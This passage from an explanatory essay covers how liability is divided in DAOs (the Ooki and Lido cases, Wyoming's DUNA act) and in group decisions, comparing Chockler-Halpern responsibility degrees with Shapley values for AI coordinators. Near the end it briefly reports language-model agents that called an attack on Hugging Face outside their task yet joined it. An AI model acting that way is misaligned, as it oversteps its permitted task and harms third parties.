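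In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant does not respond. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* sets the penalty at $643,542. McGinley (2023), in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, says the order also permanently bans the DAO from trading and from registering with the agency. The order also applies to companies that host the DAO's website or register its web address. Those companies have staff and offices, so the agency may find this part easier to enforce than the penalty.

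Of the three cases, only Ooki ended in an order to pay, but it is weak evidence about who is responsible inside a DAO because nobody contested the facts and the judgment is against the DAO, not any named holder. A Texas judge entered a similar default judgment in March 2025 against a decentralised crypto exchange that had ignored a summons posted online. Corso (2025), in *Texas Court Rules Against Unresponsive Crypto DAO*, notes that it was still unclear who would pay.

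### "Just software", with 70 employees

Lido DAO earns money from staking, in which people put up cryptocurrency as collateral for the right to check transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Each checker needs at least 32 Ether, worth more than $99,000 in November 2024, so Lido pools smaller amounts from its users. It gives users 90% of the rewards, gives the people who do the checking 5%, and keeps the other 5%, about $50 million a year.

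Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido and four investment firms because Lido had never registered the tokens as securities, which he says the law required. Registration would have required Lido to give buyers information about the investment.

Lido did not respond to Samuels's lawsuit. A company called Dolphin CL appeared "with respect to" Lido and argued that it was only a set of programs that anyone could copy, and that its votes were just "polls". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that the actions Samuels described were those of "an entity run by people". According to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, a chief marketing officer and more than 70 employees. It made no difference that other people could run their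 own copies of the software, because Samuels was suing whoever ran this one.

The judge let the claims proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. Paradigm had allegedly written code and guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance, and Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote to sell itself more tokens. A company director with such an interest would normally have to declare it, but a program that only counts tokens would count the vote anyway. The judge dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures. It had also invested in Lido, but Samuels had not adequately alleged that it was a partner, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025).

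This was again an early ruling on untested allegations, and DL News notes that it does not bind other courts. CoinGeek, a publication hostile to much of the industry, quotes the judge's explanation that holders had not all "automatically joined the partnership", because not all of them could take a meaningful part in running it. The judge left open that the evidence might show a partnership of the founders alone, or one that included every holder. ForkLog reports that Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, warned that "even posting in a forum" could make a member liable. His firm was a defendant, and his warning goes further than the ruling, but he had some reason to worry because the judge had not ruled out that every holder was a partner.

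The defendants then asked to appeal before trial, and the court refused in February 2025, according to National Law Review's *Can Investors Themselves Be Liable For A Failure To Register* (2025). Later that year, in a similar dispute, a federal appeals court ruled that partners in a DAO had waited too long to ask for private arbitration of a class action by buyers of its tokens, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit* (2025).

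### How 1% of the votes becomes the whole debt

Suppose a thief finds a flaw in the version that Max launched without an audit and steals $10 million from users. The users sue and win. The DAO's treasury consists mainly of its own tokens, which the theft has made worthless. Most token holders are known only by the codes of their digital wallets, but Priya used her real name on the forum.

If each holder owed a share proportional to their tokens, Priya would owe $100,000. If the DAO is a partnership and she is a partner, the users can demand all $10 million from her. Creditors usually have to pursue the partnership's own assets first, but here that would recover nothing. The users could collect only what Priya owns, so they would rather sue a rich investor, which helps to explain why Samuels sued four investment firms.

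A partner who pays more than her share can usually recover the excess from the others. Suppose Priya, who voted against the launch, can trace the holders of another 19% of the tokens, and they agree to split the loss in proportion to their tokens. She holds 1% of the tokens out of the traceable 20%, so she bears one-twentieth of the loss, or $500,000. That fraction is five times her share of the DAO.

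The Georgia jury in the Amazon case divided the fault for the boy's injury between the parties. Partnership law instead bases liability on membership, so dividing the blame is a matter for moral argument. This is a serious defect for Priya. But if holders owed only their own shares and 80% of the tokens were untraceable, the users would recover at most $2 million. They would bear the other $8 million themselves, even though they had no vote on the launch.

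### Passive holders, dissenters and founders

The rule is hardest to justify for passive holders. Someone who buys a few tokens on an exchange may think of them as shares, and ordinary shareholders can lose only what they invested. Such a buyer also has no practical way to register the DAO as a company. But Burns wrote that anyone holding a bZx token would be a partner. By that reasoning, a theft victim who owned a single token would share liability for her own loss, and the defendants tried to use this against the 19 plaintiffs.

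Samuels's theory is fairer because it covers only holders who can take a meaningful part in the business. In his complaint, he alleges that Lido's founders put 36% of the first billion tokens in the treasury and gave the other 64% to themselves and early investors. Paradigm later bought 100 million, about 760,000 times as many as Samuels did. These figures cover only one DAO and come from its opponent in court, but if they are right, treating Paradigm and Samuels as equal partners would make little sense.

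The theory works less well for dissenters. Priya cast 10,000 of the 90,000 votes on Max's proposal, so she participated more meaningfully than the owners of the hundreds of thousands of tokens that went unvoted. Her effort to prevent the launch could therefore count as evidence that she was a partner. Selling her tokens after the theft would not normally free her from a debt that already existed. If courts treat holders as partners because they voted, cautious holders will stop voting, and people like Max will need even fewer votes to win. A better test would be whether a holder had the power to decide an outcome, alone or with a few others. The blockchain records every vote, so a court could apply that test more easily than it could reconstruct who spoke at a board meeting, provided it could match wallets to people.

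Founders who kept control have the weakest complaint about being held liable. They chose the structure and could have limited everyone's liability by registering. In Kistner's case, one founder said publicly that the change would leave regulators with nobody to act against. Founders are also hard to reach. Of Lido's three, one lives in Cyprus, another lives on a remote Australian island territory, and the whereabouts of the third are apparently unknown. Joint liability lets a plaintiff recover the founders' share from investors who can be reached. That seems acceptable for Paradigm, which allegedly helped to run the business, but much less acceptable for Priya.

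### Wyoming's answer

A DAO can avoid the partnership rule by becoming a recognised legal entity. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming already had laws limiting DAO liability when Burns ruled. In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), a legal form designed for large groups with no central management.

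The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) requires an association to have at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose, and to choose to form under the act. The association can own property, sue and be sued in its own name. A person is not liable for the association's wrongs or broken contracts "merely because" they are a member or help manage it, and a judgment against the association is not by itself a judgment against its members. A California court should respect these limits on liability, because the state's definition of a partnership excludes groups formed under another statute.

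If Priya's DAO had formed such an association before the theft, the $10 million debt would fall differently.

| | General partnership | Wyoming association |
|---|---|---|
| The treasury | Usually pays first | Pays |
| Max | Can owe the whole debt | Owes only if his own conduct makes him liable |
| Priya, who voted no | Can owe the whole debt | Owes nothing for being a member |
| A holder who never voted | Can owe the whole debt on Burns's view, perhaps nothing on Samuels's | Owes nothing for being a member |
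| The users | Can pursue any partner they can find | Lose whatever the treasury and any wrongdoer can't pay |

The words "merely because" mean that a court could still hold Max liable for his own negligence, though it would have to decide whether proposing an unaudited launch was negligent, and whether the people who voted for it were negligent too. The act also makes it safer to defend a lawsuit, since a member can speak for the association without becoming liable for its debts.

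In return, the association may not pay dividends and must use any profits for its nonprofit purpose. According to Samuels, Lido plans eventually to distribute its revenue to token holders, and it would have to give up that plan to qualify. An association may still pay members reasonable compensation, including for voting, and may buy back their tokens if its rules allow, which could raise the value of the remaining tokens.

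The users do worst. In Wyoming, Priya no longer faces ruin for a decision she opposed, but her $10 million of protection reduces the users' chances of repayment, and the treasury is still worthless. Customers of an ordinary bankrupt company have the same problem. But a company's directors owe it duties, whereas a Wyoming association need not have any administrator, and its members owe it no such duties unless its rules impose them.

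The act's liability provisions do not make the shield conditional on insurance or a minimum reserve. A reserve alone would build up slowly. If users had $40 million on deposit and the DAO set aside 0.5% of that ($200,000) each year, it would need 50 years to cover the theft. Insurance could cover it from the start by pooling the risk across many DAOs. An insurer would probably also have refused to cover Max's launch until somebody had paid for the audit.

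## How responsibility for a joint outcome can be divided

A DAO's program counts votes on one proposal at a time, so the winning side wanted the result. But software that asks members for their reasons can reach a decision that most of them reject. Suppose three depot managers must decide whether to send a van out in a flood. The company's coordinator asks each manager two questions, takes the majority answer to each, and sends the van if both answers are yes.

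| | Is the bridge safe? | Is the road beyond it clear? | So should the van go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The software sends the van, the bridge gives way and the driver is hurt. Two of the three managers thought the van should stay where it was.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed a version in courts, which they call the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with declared purposes will run into it. The company could avoid overruling Bruno and Chloe by holding a single vote on the trip, and the van would stay at the depot. But the managers would then be on record as believing that the bridge was safe and the road was clear, but that the van should not go. A customer who asked why would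 get no coherent answer. Pettit thinks groups have to settle such conflicts by reasoning consistently as a group, even when the result differs from what most members think.

### Groups as agents

The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List take the dilemma as evidence that a group can have a view of its own. Suppose Bruno and Chloe had each answered no to both questions. One manager would still have been for the trip and two against, but the software would have kept the van at the depot. So nobody can work out the group's decision about the trip just from the managers' opinions about it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) cites formal proofs that this happens under a wide range of rules, and that a group can hold a view that none of its members shares.

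List defines an agent as anything that has beliefs and goals and can act on both. He argues that some groups qualify. If the best explanation of something's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, he thinks that is a provisional reason to believe it is one. Economists, for example, treat firms as pursuing profit, and historians of the Cold War treat the United States and the Soviet Union as rivals with strategies. The pedestrians on a street fail this test, and so do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

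A dog is an agent with beliefs and goals, but it is not a proper target of blame. For blame, List also requires that an agent can judge right from wrong and respond to that judgement, has access to the relevant information, and has control over the choice. He thinks a company with a working ethics committee can meet all three conditions. The managers and their software together probably fail the first, because no step in the procedure checks whether the trip is worth the risk to the driver.

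List illustrates what goes wrong without group responsibility with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed proportionate to the deaths. List and Pettit would have held the company itself responsible, as well as anyone at fault within it.

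### Whether the members get off lightly

An obvious objection to holding a group responsible is that a company can pay a fine while the people who ran it badly keep their jobs. But *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) reports Pettit's argument that if groups can't be blamed, their members have a reason to arrange things so that no one can be.

List argues that blaming a group does not reduce the blame its members deserve. He holds members responsible if they knowingly carried out the group's act, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. On this view, whoever decided that the coordinator would count answers question by question bears some responsibility, even though they never voted on the van.

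This answers the objection in principle, but a prosecutor with a small budget may still pursue only the company, which has money and is easy to find. List mentions a referee's suggestion that professional rules could bar people guilty of misconduct from working in the field again, which would at least be a penalty the company could not bear on their behalf.

### What makes one person responsible

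Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees start from the individual instead. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met.

1. She chose freely enough for the act to count as hers.
2. What she did was a cause of the outcome.
3. She had a reasonable opportunity to do something else.

For the second condition they use a test from legal theory called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Bruno's yes on the bridge passes because his answer and Amina's were enough for a majority on the bridge, Amina's and Chloe's were enough on the road, and these four answers would not have been enough to send the van without his.

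They read the third condition in terms of probability. Bruno meets it if another option would have made him less likely to contribute to the outcome, even if he could not have prevented it. He had such an option, because he could have answered no to both questions. So he is partly responsible for a trip he opposed, although his answer about the bridge was honest.

That may seem harsh, but the two philosophers accept similar verdicts elsewhere. *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) considers people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida and New Hampshire in the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush won both states. A vote for Al Gore would have made that less likely, so on their account the Nader voters were responsible for Bush's victory, though most of them were far from him politically.

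### When nobody is responsible

A responsibility void is an outcome that a group's members produced but for which none of them is responsible. The van is not a clear case, since Amina wanted it to go, but when a group votes on three questions, every member can oppose the result. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, describe a three-member committee that will interview a job candidate if a majority considers her good at research, a majority at teaching and a majority at administration. Each member doubts her on a different point, so she passes every question by two votes to one, although all three think she should have failed. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a version that ends in a pay cut, where the employees feel wronged and each voter can defend himself by showing that his votes were consistent.

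Pettit sees a responsibility void here, but Braham and van Hees see none if members may vote tactically, because any member could have made the interview less likely by saying no all three times. If the rules require honest answers, members don't have that option, and there is a void.

Software that collects facts usually needs honest answers. If it gives managers a reason to lie about the condition of a bridge, it could send vans over an unsafe one. Members may also not know how the software combines their answers, so they can't be expected to answer tactically. There could therefore be a responsibility void among the people who filled in the form, but not among everyone involved, because somebody chose the form and the rule for combining answers. Braham and van Hees's method judges only the people included in the model.

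Duijf and Van De Putte found that some rules leave a responsibility void even when lying is allowed. In their example, three experts advise a government on a farm policy by answering whether it would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a surplus of food, and whether a surplus is needed. The government takes the majority answer on each question, and adopts the policy if the first answer is no and the other two match each other.

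Suppose all three experts answer no, yes, no, so the policy fails, and this turns out to be a serious mistake. An expert who wanted the policy to pass could have switched her answer about the surplus to no. But that switch would have made the policy fail if the other two experts had disagreed with each other about the surplus and both thought one was needed. Switching her last answer to yes could backfire in a similar way. She had no alternative that was at least as good as her actual answers whatever the others did, and better in some cases. The same is true of her colleagues, so on this account none of them is responsible.

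The void arises because a yes to one question sometimes helps the policy and sometimes hurts it. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that no void can arise if each answer always pushes the decision in the same direction, as in the van and interview cases. Their proof assumes that members know the rule, may give any answer and have no idea how the others will vote. An operator could use the result as a design rule, but it would be hard to follow with a machine-learning model, which may count the same answer for or against a decision depending on the rest of the form.

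Responsibility voids also occur without a vote. Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have made this less likely by choosing differently. Two rescue crews could miss each other in the same way, with worse consequences. A coordinator that tells both crews where to go removes the guesswork, and if it sends them to different places, there is somebody to ask about it.

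*Voids or Fragmentation* proves, as its main result, that no procedure can avoid every problem of this kind if there are at least three possible outcomes and no one person can force whichever outcome they like. Any such procedure will allow cases in which no one is responsible for some feature of the outcome, or cases in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The second problem is called fragmentation.

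They illustrate fragmentation with a university department that is hiring an economist. Ben and Alice study social choice, the theory of voting rules, and Charlie does statistics. The vote is tied, and the chairman breaks the tie by choosing Ben. A colleague who voted for Alice is partly responsible for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man. For a colleague who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round. Only the chairman is responsible for both.

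Braham and van Hees would choose fragmentation over a void, because a void could let culpable managers escape responsibility. That seems right, and fragmentation is less of a problem than it sounds, because an inquiry into the van can still ask Bruno about the bridge and Chloe about the road. It then has to decide how much each mistake mattered, and people have tried to use numbers for this.

### Two ways to calculate a share

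Suppose a coordinator recommends that three workers at a water plant, Dina, Emil and Farah, each open a valve. They never open one without a recommendation. A pipe will burst if two or more valves are open. All three workers comply, and the burst does $120,000 of damage.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each party came to being decisive. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other choices that would have to change before this party's choice alone settled the outcome. The party's degree of responsibility is

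$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Their example is an election. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of her six voters is decisive, so $k=0$ and the degree of responsibility is 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter's choice mattered, so $k=5$ and the degree is 1/6.

At the water plant, the pipe would have held if the coordinator had made no recommendation, so the coordinator's degree of responsibility is 1. Dina alone could not have prevented the burst, because the other two valves were enough to cause it. Her choice would have been decisive if one other worker had refused, so her $k$ is 1 and her degree is 1/2, as it is for Emil and Farah.

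The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, comes from the study of how partners should share what they produce together. Imagine that the four parties join in one at a time, and charge the whole harm to the one whose arrival makes the pipe burst. The Shapley value is a party's average charge over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{those before } i \text{, with } i)-v(\text{those before } i)\big].$$

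Here $n$ is the number of parties, and $v$ is 1 if the parties listed are enough to burst the pipe and 0 otherwise. Four parties can arrive in 24 orders. The coordinator completes the harm whenever it arrives third or fourth, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so its share is 1/2. Dina completes it only if she arrives third, after the coordinator and one other worker, which happens in four orders, so her share is 1/6.

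| | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley value | Shapley share of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | 1/2 | $60,000 |
| Each worker | 1/2 | 1/6 | $20,000 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 | $120,000 |

The Shapley values add up to 1 because they divide a fixed amount, which makes them suitable for splitting a bill. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, because several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. For example, if two people rob a bank that neither could have robbed alone, each is fully responsible. Using the degrees as shares of the bill here would collect $300,000 for $120,000 of damage.

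A refusal also affects the measures differently. If Emil leaves his valve shut and the pipe still bursts, the coordinator and the other two workers were all necessary, so each has a degree of 1. Each also has a Shapley value of 1/3, which cuts the coordinator's bill from $60,000 to $40,000 even though it sent the same message. Calculating the value from the rule alone, ignoring who complied, would be worse, because Emil would still owe $20,000 for a burst he had tried to prevent.

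In a large group, each worker's share of responsibility can be very small. With 101 workers who all comply, and a pipe that bursts if 51 valves are open, the coordinator's degree of responsibility is still 1 and its Shapley value is still 1/2, while each worker has a degree of 1/51 and a Shapley value of 1/202. The workers' small shares illustrate the problem of many hands. The difference also suggests examining the coordinator first when a single coordinator directs many people.

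### Knowledge, pressure and the chance to refuse

Neither number measures blame, because both treat the three workers identically even though they differed in what they knew and how freely they could refuse. Dina and Emil had both seen a gauge that showed high pressure, while Farah's valve had no gauge. Dina could have refused without penalty, but Emil had already refused twice that month, and the plant's software stops offering shifts to anyone who refuses three times.

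To account for what a person knew, Chockler and Halpern define a separate quantity, the degree of blame. This is the degree of responsibility she should have expected to bear, given what she knew when she acted. Suppose Dina and Emil each thought there was an 80% chance that the open valves would burst the pipe, Farah thought there was a 2% chance, and everyone expected the others to comply. The degree of blame is then $0.8 \times 1/2 = 0.4$ for Dina and Emil and $0.02 \times 1/2 = 0.01$ for Farah.

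This matches most people's judgement of Farah, as long as her ignorance was innocent. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to be responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* asks whether she must be aware that she is acting wrongly or only capable of being aware of it. If Farah had covered her gauge to avoid worrying about it, Thompson's standard would replace her 2% with the figure she would have reached by looking.

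The calculation still gives Dina and Emil the same score. Emil deserves less blame because he stood to lose a few shifts and Dina stood to lose nothing, but he deserves some, because losing a few shifts is a poor reason to flood a neighbour. Halving his score could allow for the pressure on him, but the calculation gives no basis for choosing a half, and choosing it would require the moral judgement that the score was supposed to replace.

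What people regard as normal also affects their judgement. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that allows for this. At a plant where workers always comply, the dangerous recommendation is the unusual event, which is another reason to start with the coordinator. The same tendency could lead people to blame a worker who did something odd but harmless that day.

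The calculations can still be used more narrowly, to refute Dina's claim that her valve made no difference and to identify the parties an inquiry must include. The inquiry then has to find out what each of them knew and what the consequences of refusing would have been.

### Whether software can hold a share

Both measures give the largest share of responsibility to the coordinator, which is a program. List thinks that software could in principle bear responsibility. He regards a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, so anyone who accepts that companies can be responsible has no reason to rule it out for software. Like a company, software would need moral judgement, information and control to be responsible.

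He doesn't argue that software must be responsible because somebody has to be. A hurricane can do great damage for which neither a person nor the hurricane is responsible. He also accepts that the analogy with companies is incomplete, because a company is made up of people and can draw on their capacity for moral reasoning, while people only design and start a program.

A route planner or the water plant's coordinator clearly fails List's first test, since it cannot judge whether a burst pipe would be wrong. Language-model agents are harder to classify. In OpenAI's July incident, many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, which looks like a judgement about what was permissible, but then joined in. List requires an agent to act on such judgements as well as make them. One agent stayed out because it considered the activity malicious, so the agents may have some capacity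 to do this, but it was far too unreliable to base a system of accountability on.

Even a program that passed the tests would be hard to hold liable, because it has no legal personality and so can't compensate anyone. It may also have no stable identity. Several models took turns as Luna, the shop manager, and if one made a decision based on notes another had left, it is hard to say which would deserve blame. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, under which the robots would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

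Some philosophers reject the whole approach. List cites Hakli and Mäkelä, who argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collectives can be morally responsible. Others are working on groups that contain both people and software. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the programme for a July workshop, lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group of humans and AI can be blameworthy. It also lists a talk by Toni Erskine that aims to distinguish the moral agency of people, institutions and machines in order to avoid "misplaced responsibility".

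In the water plant case, we can be fairly confident that the coordinator was a cause of the burst and that no one should blame it. The Shapley value assigns half of the causal contribution to the coordinator, so someone else still has to take responsibility for that half.

### Who takes over the coordinator's share

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system is fit to be held responsible or somebody has formally taken on responsibility for it, backed by money or insurance. Where neither is realistic, he would make owners or operators strictly liable, meaning they pay for any harm the system does even if they were not at fault. He wants to prevent anyone from escaping liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

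*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, objects to both halves of the proposal. It considers requiring moral AI too onerous, because doing so is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that a transfer agreement fills a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The second objection is right about blame. A contract can require the plant's owner to pay the $60,000, but signing it doesn't make the owner guilty of anything. This may not matter to the victims of the burst, who still get paid under the contract.

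There is usually an independent reason to start with the operator. At the water plant, the operator set the coordinator's goal, profited from its work, could have switched it off and decided to penalise refusals. Unlike the parents of a grown child, who don't normally answer for what the child does, an operator runs an AI system for profit and can retrain it or shut it down. This difference weakens List's comparison of an AI system to a grown child. Matthias would reply that nobody can fairly answer for a machine that nobody can predict. List thinks unpredictability alone is not enough to excuse a manufacturer or operator, and others can judge an operator's decision to use an unpredictable system for a dangerous job.

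One of List's referees suggested a simpler legal route that does not require settling whether the software is a moral agent. Courts judge carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of the careless person's state of mind. They could judge the coordinator's recommendation by the same standard and, if it fell short, hold the operator vicariously liable, as they do with employers.

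The developer should take some or all of the share if the fault lay in the product. Suppose the developer knew, but didn't tell the plant, that the coordinator ignored pressure readings above a certain level. The developer, unlike the operator, then had reason to expect the recommendation. Under Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero's 2026 proposal, the two firms would have settled this in advance.

Replacing the software with the people behind it changes how responsibility is divided. Suppose the recommendation required both the developer's faulty code and the operator's decision to use it. There are now five parties: the developer, the operator and the three workers. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the developer and operator a degree of 1 each, and each worker still has 1/2. The Shapley value gives the developer and operator 35% each and each worker 10%. The two firms would together owe $84,000,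 compared with the coordinator's $60,000, and each worker would owe $12,000 instead of $20,000. These amounts change even though everyone behaved the same way, because the investigator has counted one party as two.

Braham and van Hees make a similar point with a borrowed example about a neglected plant. A friend who promised to water it and forgot seems to have caused its death, but the Queen of England didn't water it either. She is absent from a model because somebody decided beforehand whose conduct was relevant. A company could exploit the freedom to make that decision, for instance by insisting that its software and engineers count as one party. A court that used the Shapley value would need a rule about who counts before it saw the results.

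Sometimes the members adopted the coordinator themselves. Suppose Dina, Emil and Farah own the water plant together and voted two to one to install a free program, with Emil against. They are then the operator as well as the workers. Each owes $20,000 for opening a valve, and Dina and Farah could reasonably split the coordinator's $60,000 share, so they would pay $50,000 each and Emil $20,000. Partnership law might instead let the neighbours demand the full $120,000 from Emil, as it might from a DAO member who voted no.

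Emil's discount depends on how the vote went. If the other two had installed the program after a demonstration that hid its weakness, whoever gave the demonstration should pay some of the extra $30,000 that each of them owes. If Emil had voted no but then collected his part of the savings for a year without mentioning the gauge, he would have a weaker case for paying less than they do.
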